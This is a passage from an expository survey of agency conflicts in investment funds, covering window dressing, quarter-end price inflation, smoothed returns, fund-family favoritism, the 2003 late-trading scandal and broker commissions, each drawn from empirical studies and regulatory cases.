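*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) found that including an option in a risk-averse manager's pay does not always lead her to take more risk. The option ties her wealth closely to the fund, so when the fund is well above the threshold at which the option pays, she may take less risk than she would with her own savings. In Carpenter's model, however, her risk-taking grows without limit as the fund approaches bankruptcy. Lee and colleagues found that mutual fund managers with money in their own funds shifted risk less.

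A manager who expects to stay in business has future fees to protect. Say she runs a $100 million fund and charges a 2 percent annual management fee plus 20 percent of gains. Over three years, she would collect $6 million in management fees by taking no risk. If she instead makes one bet at the start, with even odds of gaining or losing 20 percent, a win brings a $4 million performance fee and about $2.4 million a year in management fees, for a total of $11.2 million. If she loses, her clients leave and she collects nothing. The bet is worth $5.6 million on average, which is less than she would earn without it. If she had only one year left, the bet would be worth $3.2 million on average, compared with $2 million for taking no risk.

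Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks*, showed that even a manager who cares only about her expected pay will limit her risk under a high-water mark if the contract has no fixed end. A large loss delays every later performance fee because the fund must first return to its old mark, and the gain this requires grows faster than the loss. A fund that loses 5 percent needs to gain 5.3 percent, while one that loses 50 percent needs to gain 100 percent. In their model, convex pay leads to extreme gambling only when the manager's horizon is also short.

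Some performance contracts favor the short term. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, estimated that mutual funds with performance fees have stronger short-term incentives than other funds, but similar or weaker incentives from the value of their future fees.

*Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) finds that hedge funds' tendency to take more risk after performing poorly was significantly weaker in funds with a high-water mark and in funds that faced little immediate danger of closing. A high-water mark gives a manager who is below it a short-term reason to gamble, since she otherwise earns almost nothing that year. But it also carries her losses into later years, whereas a manager without one starts each year with a clean slate, so her losses cost her less. Hedge funds choose their own terms, and managers who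 plan to stay may accept a high-water mark more readily, so the mark itself may not explain all of the difference.

Managers with convex pay seem to take more risk when a bonus is within reach and they have little to lose if the bet fails. This claim is better supported than the broader one that losing managers gamble with their clients' money, since many losing managers become more cautious.

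## Window dressing, quarter-end price inflation and smoothed returns

A manager can also make a fund look better while leaving its long-run value about the same or slightly lower. Clients see a list of holdings a few times a year and a return calculated from prices. The manager can trade exchange-listed holdings just before the reporting date, and she largely estimates the value of holdings that rarely trade herself.

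### Holdings that change before clients see them

A fund manager who has held a collapsing stock for most of the quarter can sell it in the last week and buy one that has soared. The fund's published holdings then suggest that she saw the rise coming. Economists call this window dressing. Clients pay for the extra trades and gain nothing from the new stock's earlier rise.

Lakonishok, Shleifer, Thaler and Vishny (1991), in *Window Dressing by Pension Fund Managers*, found that managers of US pension money sold more of their losing stocks in the fourth quarter. They more likely did this to get rid of the losers before the year-end review than to save tax or because they expected the stocks to keep falling. Many individuals sell losing stocks in the fourth quarter to reduce their taxes, but pension plans generally pay no tax on investment gains. A manager who simply expected falling stocks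 to keep falling would have no reason to wait for the fourth quarter.

Money market funds, which hold short-term debt, have an incentive to look safe. David Musto, in *Investment Decisions Depend on Portfolio Disclosures* (1999), found that funds that could hold both government and private debt held more government debt around disclosure dates than at other times. Their disclosed portfolios therefore looked safer than the ones they usually held.

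Window dressing changes the list of holdings but can't change the return the fund has already earned, so a comparison of the two can expose it. Agarwal, Gay and Ling (2014), in *Window dressing in mutual funds*, calculated

gap = return on the disclosed portfolio if held all quarter − the fund's actual return,

after allowing for expenses and trading costs. Suppose a fund starts the quarter with $100 million, half in a stock that stays flat and half in one that falls 20 percent. It ends with $90 million, a loss of 10 percent. Just before the quarter ends, the manager swaps the loser for a stock that has risen 30 percent. Anyone who had held the disclosed portfolio all quarter would have gained about 11 percent, so the gap is about 21 percentage points.

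A manager whose honest strategy is to buy recent winners will also have a large gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove deception. But she would buy winners steadily throughout the year. In data on 2,623 US stock funds from 1998 to 2008, Agarwal and colleagues found that purchases of winners were bunched near quarter-ends and that the practice was more pronounced in December, which fits window dressing better.

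Agarwal and colleagues use the timing of disclosure to explain why managers risk window dressing even when clients can make this comparison. Clients learn the return when the quarter ends, but the fund has up to 60 days to publish its holdings. If the fund does well during this delay, clients may conclude that the manager has become better at picking stocks, and the winning stocks among its published holdings support that belief. If it does badly, they are more likely to suspect window dressing. Fund flows matched this explanation. Window dressers attracted more money than other funds with similar results after a good delay period, and less after a bad one.

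Window dressing is therefore a gamble that suits managers with little to lose. Managers who did it tended to have poor records and little skill, and they traded heavily at high cost. Their funds also did worse afterward, so clients who took the disclosed holdings as a sign of skill were, on average, wrong.

Researchers disagree about how common window dressing is. Hu and colleagues (2014) examined institutions' trades and concluded that it was not widespread. Agarwal and colleagues reply that only some funds do it. They add that the 2014 data combined all the funds in a company and used calendar quarters, while funds disclose by fiscal quarter. Both findings can be right if a minority of weak managers is responsible.

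### Raising the closing price

A mutual fund calculates its net asset value from the last price at which each of its stocks traded that day. A manager who already owns a thinly traded stock can buy a little more just before the close, push up the price, and raise the value of all the shares she holds. This is known as portfolio pumping. Regulators call it marking the close and treat it as illegal.

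*Essays on Agency Conflicts in Mutual Funds* (Duong, 2008) quotes an example from an SEC case against an adviser called Schultz Investment. At 3:57 p.m. on December 31, 2003, three minutes before the close, Schultz ordered 80,750 shares of a security that had been trading at $5.90. The order made up 76 percent of the day's volume, and the price closed at $6.30. That rise would have added $400,000 to the reported value of a portfolio for every million shares already held.

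The main evidence that mutual funds did this comes from *Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002), which used daily returns on 2,829 US stock funds from 1985 to 1997. On the last trading day of the year, 80 percent of the funds beat the S&P 500, but only 37 percent did on the next trading day. At the other quarter-ends, the figures were 62 and 40 percent. The table shows the size of the effect in fund indexes from 1992 to 2000, measured as the extra return, in percentage points, compared with S&P 500 index funds and with an ordinary day.

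| Date | Small-company growth funds, last day | Next day | Large-company growth funds, last day | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end | +1.74 | −0.96 | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Other quarter-ends | +0.87 | −0.83 | +0.15 | −0.17 |
| Other month-ends | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Carhart and colleagues estimated that the inflation over the four quarter-ends adds up to about 0.5 percent a year for large-company funds and well over 2 percent for small-company funds, whose stocks are easier to move. Much of each rise disappears the next day, so these totals are not yearly losses. The practice harms whoever buys at the inflated price. Someone who put $10,000 into a typical small-company growth fund on December 31 was about $96 behind by the end of the next trading day, and clients who sold on December 31 made a corresponding gain. Savers whose retirement plans invest automatically at the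 end of the month are particularly exposed.

Several details point to deliberate buying. Funds that rose more on the last day of a quarter fell more the next day, which was not usual at other times. Much of the rise in stock prices came in the last half hour of trading, when the smallest fifth of companies gained 1.12 percentage points more than usual at year-end and the largest fifth only 0.14. The number of trades in that half hour was 17 percent above normal at year-end, 14 percent above at other quarter-ends, and close to normal at the ends of other months.

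Carhart and colleagues found no sign that many managers were inflating prices to move their funds just past the S&P 500. That would have left unusually few funds just below the index and unusually many just above it, but 86 funds finished the year 0.1 percentage points behind, 81 tied, and 74 finished 0.1 points ahead. The inflation was greatest among funds that were already performing best. Funds in the top 5 percent going into the last day of the year beat the index by 1.11 points that day, compared with 0.62 points for the rest. This fits Sirri and Tufano's finding that a rise in the rankings attracts the most money near the top.

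### Innocent explanations for the quarter-end rise

The reversal appeared only at quarter-ends. Funds investing the money they receive from workers' month-end pay could raise prices, but this should happen every month. Tax-motivated selling could explain unusual prices in December but not in March, June or September.

Companies may buy back their own shares more often on the last day of a quarter, which could also raise prices. According to Duong, Sean Collins raised this objection in 2004 and added that a fund's value can rise and fall because one of its stocks jumps on the last day and a different one drops on the next. Duong therefore built a narrower measure that counted only stocks that beat the S&P 500 in the last half hour of the quarter and trailed it the next day, then subtracted what the same pattern produced on ordinary days. Buybacks are unlikely to cause price rises in that half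 hour, because the SEC's rule protecting companies from manipulation claims doesn't cover purchases made then. The pattern was still present but smaller, at about 0.10 percent of a fund's value per quarter from 1993 to 2001, and 0.21 percent for small-company funds.

It is harder to rule out that a fund benefited from somebody else's buying. Many managers own the same stocks, so one who pumps a stock also raises the reported returns of honest rivals who hold it. An SEC official whose task force was investigating the practice said that some managers may know the market tends to rise at these times and benefit without trading at all, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC probing funds for 'portfolio pumping'*. Carhart and colleagues could not see who had placed each order, but they found that at year-end, stocks held by the best-performing funds were inflated by about a quarter of a percentage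 point more than other stocks of similar size and recent performance. This is good evidence that some mutual fund managers pumped stocks, though a jump in one fund's value on December 31 would be only weak evidence that its manager did so.

Hedge funds also seem to have inflated stock prices at quarter-end. In *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?* (2013), Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues found that the stocks hedge funds owned most heavily rose by an extra 0.30 percent on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25 percent the next day. The effect was stronger for funds with more to gain from a higher ranking.

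### What changed after 2001

Duong and Meschke (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds*, found that pumping by individual mutual funds nearly disappeared from their data after 2001. The average inflation from 2002 to 2006 was close to zero, and for small-company funds it was less than 0.02 percent a quarter. Congress had passed no new law against pumping. Duong and Meschke think the most likely cause was attention from researchers and the press, which led to pressure from investors and enforcement by the SEC. They tested and rejected other explanations, including the end of the 1990s bull market and the switch to quoting share prices in cents.

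Some funds that inflated their quarter-end prices may only have become harder to catch. *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2020) examines funds close to the cutoff between two Morningstar star ratings, where a tiny improvement in returns can attract a lot of money. On the last day of the month, these funds earned slightly more than funds further from a cutoff, and part of the difference reversed on the next trading day. This happened mainly at quarter-ends in the early years, and later mainly at the ends of other months, which regulators had less reason to watch.

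Kim used Morningstar's change of method in June 2002 to check that managers were targeting star ratings. He recalculated the rating cutoffs using the new method for the years before the change and the old method for the years after. Funds near these false cutoffs showed no unusual returns. Funds near a real cutoff gained only an extra 0.006 to 0.014 percentage points, or roughly a dollar on a $10,000 investment.

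Fund companies may also have used some of their funds to inflate the returns of others. Wang (2017), in *Portfolio Pumping in Mutual Fund Families*, found that after 2002, managers of a company's ordinary funds bought stocks that its star funds already held. This raised the star funds' quarter-end returns without their own managers placing an order. The ordinary funds that did this most received about $24 million more new money in the next quarter than those that did it least. Wang tested and rejected the explanation that all the managers were following the same research.

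Colleagues seem to deter managers from pumping. Patel and Sarkissian (2021), in *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure*, found that year-end inflation was 45 percent lower in funds run by teams than in those run by one person, and lower still in funds with larger teams. An earlier draft, *Deception and Managerial Structure* (2013), found that single managers also sold more of their worst stocks in the fourth quarter, while teams did not. Companies choose which funds get teams, so peer pressure may not explain the whole difference. The draft also found that the worst-performing single managers pumped the most. Duong likewise found pumping at both ends of the rankings, so Carhart and colleagues' result for top funds may not hold in other periods.

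### Returns that lag behind the truth

A fund that owns rarely traded bonds or whole companies has no closing price to push up. Its manager has to estimate what the holdings are worth, often starting from an old price or the previous estimate. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, modeled the result as a weighted average of current and past true returns:

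reported return = θ₀ × this month's true return + θ₁ × last month's + θ₂ × the month before's,

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the holdings lose 10 percent this month and then stay flat, the fund reports losses of 5, 3 and 2 percent. The whole loss eventually appears, so the average return is right, but the fund looks calmer than it is. If true returns are independent from month to month,

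reported volatility = √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) × true volatility ≈ 0.62 × true volatility.

The Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the return on cash divided by volatility, therefore rises by a factor of about 1.6. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 will report about 0.8. Smoothing also makes the fund look less exposed to the stock market. If its holdings rise and fall exactly with stocks, a month-by-month comparison of returns will show only half of that exposure, because the rest appears in the fund's reported returns one and two months late. Even a performance measure designed to resist manipulation will be distorted if it is calculated from these reported returns.

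Clients can detect smoothing because it makes returns predictable. With these weights, the correlation between one month's reported return and the next is 0.55, although the true returns are uncorrelated. A simpler check is to use yearly returns, because most delayed gains and losses are reported within the same year. Yearly reported volatility is therefore about 97 percent of the true figure.

Getmansky and colleagues concluded that hedge fund returns are smooth most likely because the funds own assets that seldom trade. An honest manager who values them at the last available price will produce the same pattern as one who deliberately spreads a loss over three months.

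Stale prices can still hurt clients. After the 10 percent loss in the example, a client who leaves at the end of the first month receives about $95 for holdings worth $90, and the clients who stay pay the difference. Pension trustees who rely on the understated volatility may also put too much of the plan's money into the fund.

### Telling stale prices from deceit

An honest delay affects gains and losses alike and doesn't depend on what the manager stands to earn. Researchers therefore look for errors in returns whose direction or timing benefits the manager.

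Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, combined the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses. In a smooth distribution, the two would be about equally common. The shortage of small losses disappeared among funds that held easily traded assets and in the three months before an audit. This suggests that managers round small losses up to small gains when nobody can easily check. According to Kim's account of the study, the motive was strongest at young hedge funds, which lose more clients when they report a loss.

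Performance fees could produce some of the same pattern. In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting? Or Not?* (2014), Jorion and Schwarz pointed out that funds report returns after performance fees, which reduce only gains. With a 20 percent fee, gains between 0 and 1.25 percent are reported as gains between 0 and 1 percent. If all small returns were equally common before fees, there would be 25 percent more reported returns between 0 and 1 percent than between −1 and 0, even with no misreporting. This is a serious objection to using the shortage of small losses to measure how often managers lie. Fees don't explain as well why the shortage would disappear before an audit, since managers charge them in those months too.

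*Do Hedge Funds Manage Their Reported Returns?* (Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, 2011) found that hedge funds reported higher returns in December than in other months. Managers commonly collect their performance fee at the end of the year, and the difference was greater for funds with more to gain from a good year and more room to adjust their valuations. The extra return came mainly from gains that the funds had underreported earlier in the year. There was only weak evidence that they had borrowed returns from the following January.

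A manager who earns 1.5 percent in May but reports 1 percent builds up a reserve, which she can use in December once she knows how much she needs. The December gains were larger where the fee at stake was larger. Honest but cautious managers might also raise their estimates as the year-end audit approaches, but caution would not explain the link to fees. The December result is therefore better evidence of deceit than smooth returns alone.

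### Private equity values during fundraising

Private equity managers have a strong reason to report high values while they are raising their next fund. They usually start raising it before they have sold most of the companies in the current one, so prospective investors have to judge them partly on the managers' own estimates of what those companies are worth. Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke (2013), in *How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, studied the records of CalPERS, the pension plan for California's public employees. The reported values were generally cautious, but they were inflated while managers were raising a new fund and fell back afterward.

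Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, agreed that some managers with poor results inflated values during fundraising. But these managers were less likely to raise another fund, so Brown and colleagues concluded that investors, on average, detect the inflation. The best managers seemed to understate values, perhaps to avoid reporting a fall later.

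Weak managers would have had trouble raising money anyway, so their failure doesn't prove that investors spotted the inflated values, only that inflating them usually wasn't enough to make up for a poor record. An investor deciding whether to commit $50 million for ten years can pay analysts to examine each company in the manager's old fund, but a saver putting $10,000 into a mutual fund on December 31 will not check which stocks jumped minutes before the market closed.

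Some investors may even want inflated valuations. In *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity* (2022), Jackson, Ling and Naranjo argue that managers boost interim returns partly to please investors' staff, who have to report results to their trustees. A pension plan official who recognizes that an estimate is generous has little reason to complain if it improves her own record. The estimate then misleads the trustees and the plan's members, who know less about the investments.

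### Discounted stakes and private loans

An investor who wants to leave a private equity fund early can sell the stake, usually for less than its reported value. US accounting rules generally let a fund that buys the stake value it at the figure the private equity manager reports. Suppose an open-ended fund pays $80 million for a stake with a reported value of $100 million. It can then record a gain of $20 million, or 25 percent, almost at once, even though the underlying companies have not changed. If the fund charges a 12.5 percent performance fee on unrealized gains, its manager earns $2.5 million.

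The gain is real if the seller was in a hurry and accepted too little, but fictitious if the discount existed because the reported value was out of date. In the second case, anyone who then buys into the fund at its stated value overpays. The manager need not break any rule in either case. The first-day gain is also a poor guide to later returns, because the fund can repeat it only by buying more discounted stakes, and as the fund grows it has to buy more of them for the same effect on its return.

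Private credit funds lend directly to companies and often hold the loans until they are repaid, so there may be no sale to test a valuation. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that BlackRock had cut the value of its loans to Renovo Home Partners, a home-improvement company, to zero, about a month after valuing them at their full face amount. Clients can therefore get little warning of a loss from reported values. The sudden write-down doesn't establish whether the earlier figure was an honest mistake, because a borrower's finances can also collapse quickly.

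The Financial Conduct Authority examined how UK firms handle such estimates in *Private Market Valuation Practices* (2025), which covered private loans as well as private equity. It found many good practices, and most firms had recognized that a manager whose fee depends on the valuation has a conflict of interest. Firms were less thorough about other conflicts, such as the use of valuations in marketing to new investors. Many also had no clear rule for when an unexpected event should trigger a new valuation. Without such a rule, a manager can revalue promptly after good news but wait for the next scheduled date after bad news, and outsiders would struggle to tell that choice from an ordinary delay.

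## Conflicts inside fund families and the 2003 trading scandal

Most mutual funds belong to a fund family, a group of funds run by the same company. Each fund is legally separate, and its clients are entitled to loyalty from its manager. But the company collects fees from all its funds, so it can profit from hurting one fund's clients if that attracts enough money to another fund.

Gaspar, Massa and Matos (2006), in *Favoritism in Mutual Fund Families*, estimated what a fund company could gain by shifting returns between its funds. A fund in the top quarter of its style that earned an extra 1.5 percent in a year would attract new money worth about 5 percent of its assets, while a fund in the bottom quarter that earned 1.5 percent less would lose only about 0.85 percent. If each fund has $1 billion and charges 1 percent a year, shifting $15 million of gains from the weak fund to the strong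 one leaves the company with about $42 million more to manage and about $420,000 a year in extra fees, while its clients as a group gain nothing.

That calculation depends on investors rewarding winners more than they punish losers, which Spiegel and Zhang disputed. Even if they are right, the company prefers money in its expensive funds. In Gaspar and colleagues' data, a family's high-fee funds cost clients an average of 2.2 percent a year, including part of any sales load, and its low-fee funds cost 0.9 percent.

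A fund company can shift gains between its funds by giving its best investments to the ones it favors. It can also have one fund buy what another needs to sell, or use one fund's cash to help another through heavy withdrawals. US law restricts dealings between sister funds but lets them trade with each other at the market price. Even a trade at that price can help one fund at the other's expense, for example if the buyer didn't want the stock.

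### Favored funds

Gaspar and colleagues studied the actively managed stock funds of the 50 largest US families from 1991 to 2001. They treated a fund as valuable to its family if it had high fees, a good return so far that year, or a short record. They paired each valuable fund with a less valuable one from the same family and measured the gap between the two funds' returns, after subtracting the average return for each fund's style.

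Expensive funds might have better managers, so a gap alone would not be evidence of favoritism. They therefore replaced the less valuable fund in each pair with a similar fund from another family and measured the gap again. The table shows both gaps in percentage points a month.

| Pair of funds | Same family | Similar fund from another family |
|---|---|---|
| High fee minus low fee | 0.05 | 0.00 |
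| High return so far this year minus low | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Young minus old | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Most of the gap between leading and trailing funds also exists between funds from different families, so only the remainder can be favoritism. After further adjustments, belonging to the same family added 0.04 to 0.06 percentage points a month to the gap between high-fee and low-fee funds, and 0.21 to 0.28 points to the gap between funds with strong and weak past performance. The largest estimate is about 3.3 percentage points a year. There was no clear favoritism toward young funds.

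Gaspar and colleagues' results don't fit the explanation that a family helps whichever fund is struggling, as a kind of insurance. Each fund would then sometimes give help and sometimes receive it, so high-fee and leading funds would not come out ahead on average.

They also looked at how families divided up initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. IPO shares often jump on the first day, and a fund company has some discretion over which of its funds get them. The IPOs held by high-fee funds rose an average of 44.0 percent on the first day, compared with 30.6 percent for those held by low-fee funds. Leading funds also held IPOs with larger first-day gains than trailing funds did, but that is weaker evidence because the gains themselves raise a fund's ranking. The comparison by fees avoids this problem, though high-fee funds may have been more likely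 to specialize in the young companies whose shares were jumping.

The SEC found that Dreyfus had given a new fund, Dreyfus Aggressive Growth, a disproportionate share of sought-after IPOs. First-day gains on these shares made up 76 percent of the fund's return in its first six months. The fund topped Morningstar's rankings in the first quarter of 1996, and its assets grew from $2 million to $154 million in a year.

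Gaspar and colleagues found that the gap between favored and other funds was larger when sister funds traded the same stocks in opposite directions. They had only quarterly holdings data, so they could not tell whether the funds had traded with each other. By their rough estimate, IPOs and opposite trades together explain about a quarter of the gap for performance. Some of the rest may come from fund companies giving their best managers to their most valuable funds, which is still favoritism but does not take gains that other clients had already earned.

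Later evidence is mixed. A University of New South Wales thesis, *Familial support in the mutual fund performance competition*, repeated the analysis with newer data and a modified method and found no cross-subsidy. Because both the data and the method changed, it is hard to say whether the practice had faded or the original result was not robust. *ESG Favoritism in Mutual Fund Families* (2024) used a similar comparison with outside funds and found that families favored funds marketed as environmental, social and governance (ESG) investments by around 2 percent a year, mainly to keep them from underperforming.

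### Lending a hand to a sister fund

A fund that faces heavy withdrawals may have to sell stocks quickly at poor prices. Goncalves-Pinto and Schmidt, in *Co-Insurance in Mutual Fund Families*, describe trading within a fund family as a potentially important source of cash for such a fund. If a sister fund wants the same stocks and pays a fair price, both funds' clients can benefit. The conflict arises when the sister fund would not otherwise have bought them.

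*Conflicting Family Values in Mutual Fund Families* (Bhattacharya, Lee and Pool, 2012) studies funds of funds that invest only in other funds from their own family. In 2007, 27 of the 30 largest US families offered such funds. Savers often hold them through retirement plans, for example as target-date funds, which change their mix of investments as a retirement year approaches.

Using data from October 2002 to January 2008, Bhattacharya and colleagues divided each ordinary fund's flows into money from its family's funds of funds and money from everyone else. The two usually moved together, except in the tenth of funds with the heaviest outside withdrawals, which averaged 5.6 percent of assets. Funds of funds put more money into these funds than into any other group, about 0.6 percent of assets on average, which replaced more than a tenth of the outside withdrawals. Among those that funds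 of funds held or traded, the new money replaced over a third.

Bhattacharya and colleagues found that rebalancing, the innocent explanation fund managers offered, accounted for only part of the support for distressed funds. A target-date fund has to keep set proportions in stocks and bonds, so it automatically buys more of whichever kind of investment falls in value. The distressed funds the managers bought went on to underperform, while their other purchases did well. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the managers knew from inside the company that outsiders were wrong to withdraw.

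Several details suggest that the support was meant to prevent forced sales. It was stronger for funds whose holdings were harder to sell, and absent for money market and Treasury funds, which can easily raise cash. Funds of funds that invested outside their own family gave no such support, although they operate under different rules. Families also did not support funds whose withdrawals had lasted a year, perhaps because those funds were beyond help.

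Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that supporting distressed funds cost clients of funds of funds up to 0.07 percent a month, or about $85 a year on a $10,000 investment. The industry-wide cost was $88 million a month, compared with savings of about $107 million a month for the distressed funds. These figures are crude, and clients of funds of funds recovered some of the cost when they already owned part of the fund being helped. Still, a company can increase its clients' combined wealth while being disloyal to some of them. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no disclosure in the prospectuses they examined that savers' money might support other funds.

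### The provider's own funds on retirement menus

Fund companies also help employers run 401(k) retirement plans. A company that keeps a plan's records or holds its assets often helps choose the funds on its menu, including the company's own. US pension law requires the people who choose the funds to act solely in the interest of employees, and employees have sued over menus they thought broke this rule.

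Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2015), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, collected the menus of 2,494 plans from 1998 to 2009. A fund company served as trustee for about three-quarters of them. Most of these plans also offered other companies' funds, so Pool and colleagues could compare how a trustee treated its own funds and its rivals'.

Among funds in the bottom tenth for performance over the previous three years, plans dropped 25.5 percent of outside funds each year but only 13.7 percent of the trustee's own. Among funds in the top tenth, plans dropped about 15 percent of each group. Weak funds had the most to gain from this protection, because other investors were already withdrawing money from them.

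The trustee's own funds tended to be cheaper and simpler than outside funds, so plans might have had good reasons to keep them. To rule this out, Pool and colleagues looked at funds that appeared in the same year on at least one menu run by the fund's own company and at least one run by another company. They found much the same pattern when they compared how different plans treated the same fund.

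The poorly performing funds of their own that trustees kept on their menus trailed by about 3.96 percent over the next year, after adjustments for risk and style. This suggests that trustees did not keep them because they knew the funds were about to recover. An employee with $20,000 in one of these funds would have ended up roughly $790 behind. Employees could have avoided the loss by choosing other funds on the menu, but they generally did not respond to poor performance.

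Employers don't necessarily object, because a provider that expects to earn fees from its own funds may charge them less for running the plan, while employees bear the cost. Pool and colleagues' sample covers only plans that offered the employer's own stock, because those plans had to file the reports the study used, but it includes many of the largest US plans.

### Trading at yesterday's price

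The conflict became a public scandal in September 2003, when New York Attorney General Eliot Spitzer accused the hedge fund Canary Capital Partners of exploiting mutual funds with the help of the companies that ran them. The complaint described two practices, late trading and market timing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Fund Firms Face Favoritism Probe*.

US mutual funds usually set their daily price at 4 p.m. in New York, and anyone who orders later should get the next day's price. Late trading, which is illegal, means ordering after 4 p.m. but still getting that day's price. If a company reports excellent profits at 5 p.m., a late trader can buy a fund that owns the company's shares before the fund's price reflects the news.

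Market timers ordered before 4 p.m. but picked days when the fund's price was out of date. The Tokyo stock exchange closes in the middle of the night in New York, so a US fund that used Tokyo's closing prices was using prices about 14 hours old. If US stocks rose strongly during the day, Japanese stocks were likely to rise the next morning, and timers could buy the fund before they did. Timers could lose money on any one trade, but they expected to profit over many trades if they were right more often than wrong.

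Frequent trading of this kind is not illegal in itself. But according to CBS News, fund companies said in their prospectuses that they discouraged or prohibited it, so a company that secretly let a favored client do it was misleading its other investors.

Either practice takes money from a fund's other clients. Suppose a fund has 10 million shares priced at $10.00, but its holdings are really worth $10.20 a share, or $102 million. A trader puts in $10 million and receives 1 million new shares. When prices catch up, and before the manager has invested the new cash, each share is worth

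($102 million + $10 million) / 11 million = $10.18.

The trader's shares are now worth about $10,182,000, so she has gained $182,000. The other clients have $101,818,000 instead of $102 million, so they have lost the same amount. Each of them is about 0.18 percent worse off, which nobody would notice on a statement, but if this happened twice a month, they would lose more than 4 percent a year.

The same trick works when prices fall, as it did for the client who left a fund with smoothed returns before the fund reported its full loss.

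### What the companies got in return

ThinkAdvisor (2003) reported that Canary invested large amounts of "sticky money" in the companies' funds in return for being allowed to trade this way. Canary agreed to leave this money in place, where it would earn steady fees for the companies.

Suppose the trader in the example leaves $20 million for a year in another of the company's funds, which charges 1 percent. The company earns $200,000 in fees. Her trade costs the first fund's clients $182,000, but the company loses less than $2,000 a year because it collects only a percentage of their assets. The company therefore has a strong reason to accept the deal, even though its clients would never agree to it.

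Spitzer said that Canary's manager, Edward Stern, had special relationships with Bank of America, Janus, Banc One, Strong Capital Management and many other fund companies, according to ThinkAdvisor. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the arrangement with Bank of America began in April 2001, when one of the bank's brokers approached Canary for business. According to Munson's summary of *State of New York v. Canary Capital Partners, LLC*, Canary traded late daily from 2000 to 2003, targeted dozens of funds and took tens of millions of dollars from them.

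Fund firms had other such clients besides Canary. In 2004 complaints, Spitzer and the SEC alleged that executives at the firm that sold Columbia's funds had made market-timing agreements with at least nine investors, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Spitzer, SEC Set Sights on FleetBoston's Columbia* (2004).

The economist Eric Zitzewitz was already measuring the losses when the scandal broke. In *Who Cares About Shareholders?* (2003), he used daily fund flows to estimate that market timing was costing long-term investors about $5 billion a year. International stock funds lost the most, around 1 percent of their assets a year by 2001. In *How Widespread Was Late Trading in Mutual Funds?* (2006), he tested whether money had flowed into funds on days when the market rose after 4 p.m., a rise that honest investors could not have known about when they ordered. He found signs of late trading at more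 than half of the fund families he examined and estimated the cost at roughly $400 million a year. Market timing therefore probably did far more damage than late trading, although only late trading was always illegal.

### Penalties and new rules

Canary settled for $40 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and Stern agreed not to trade mutual funds or manage public funds for ten years. Bank of America paid more than half a billion dollars, according to The New York Sun's *Defense Fighting Back in Spitzer's First Market-Timing Case*. Spitzer criminally charged only the Bank of America broker in the Canary case, and a jury acquitted him of most of the charges in 2005.

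Investors also punished the companies. Stephen Choi and Marcel Kahan found in *The Market Penalty for Mutual Fund Scandals* (2007) that fund companies involved in scandals suffered significant withdrawals. Clients who overlook a fee of 1 percent a year may still leave when a prosecutor accuses the company of cheating them. But clients could not have seen the trades that diluted their shares, so they could punish the company only after someone else had uncovered the misconduct.

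The SEC required funds to appoint a chief compliance officer and to explain in their prospectuses how they deal with frequent trading and out-of-date prices. A fund can remove the timer's profit by estimating what its foreign stocks are worth at 4 p.m. in New York instead of using their last closing prices. In the example, the trader would have had no out-of-date price to exploit if the fund had priced its shares at $10.20. A 2005 rule also let funds charge investors a fee of up to 2 percent if they sell soon after buying. The maximum fee on the trader's $10.18 million would have been about $204,000, more than her profit.

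Late trading is harder to prevent because brokers and retirement plan administrators are allowed to pass on orders after 4 p.m. if they received them before then. The fund has to trust them about when each order arrived. In 2003 the SEC proposed requiring that orders reach the fund or a central clearing agency by 4 p.m., but it did not adopt the rule.

Out-of-date prices remain a problem in bond funds, which have to estimate the value of bonds that rarely trade. Choi, Kronlund and Oh found in *Sitting Bucks* (2022) that the reported values of US bond funds were often stale, which made the funds' returns partly predictable and let opportunistic investors profit at the expense of those who stayed. Any client who suspects that a bond fund's price is too high can sell their shares at that price without a secret deal with the manager.

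Clients who stay in a fund can lose money even when its price is accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the remaining clients bear the cost of the sales the fund makes to pay those who leave. A client who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first.

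## Commissions, excessive trading and automated advice

Many savers buy the funds that a broker or adviser recommends, and the fund company often pays for the sale. In the United States, an investment adviser usually charges a percentage of the client's assets and owes the client a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and with care. A broker usually earns a commission on each purchase, and the amount can depend on the product.

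### A sale through a broker

Suppose the schoolteacher invests $50,000 through an independent broker, who can sell funds from many companies. Christoffersen, Evans and Musto found in *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (2013) that clients of such brokers paid an average front-end load of 2.77 percent from 1993 to 2009, of which brokers received 2.30 percent. At those rates she pays $1,385, of which $1,150 goes to the broker's side and $235 to the fund's distributor. Another fund might charge the same load but pass on an extra 0.4 percentage points, or $200, to the broker. She pays the same either way, so she has little reason to ask how the load is split.

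Christoffersen and colleagues used this split to separate the broker's motives from the client's. US funds had to tell the SEC how much load they collected and how much of it went to brokers. The study estimated what a fund with a given load, size, style and recent performance would normally pay brokers, then checked whether funds that paid more attracted more money. They did when the brokers were independent, and each extra dollar paid came with $14.20 of new investment. Extra pay brought in no extra money when the brokers belonged to the fund's own company and had few rival offers to compare. Higher total loads came with less new investment, so clients seem to have resisted the charge while brokers responded to their share of it.

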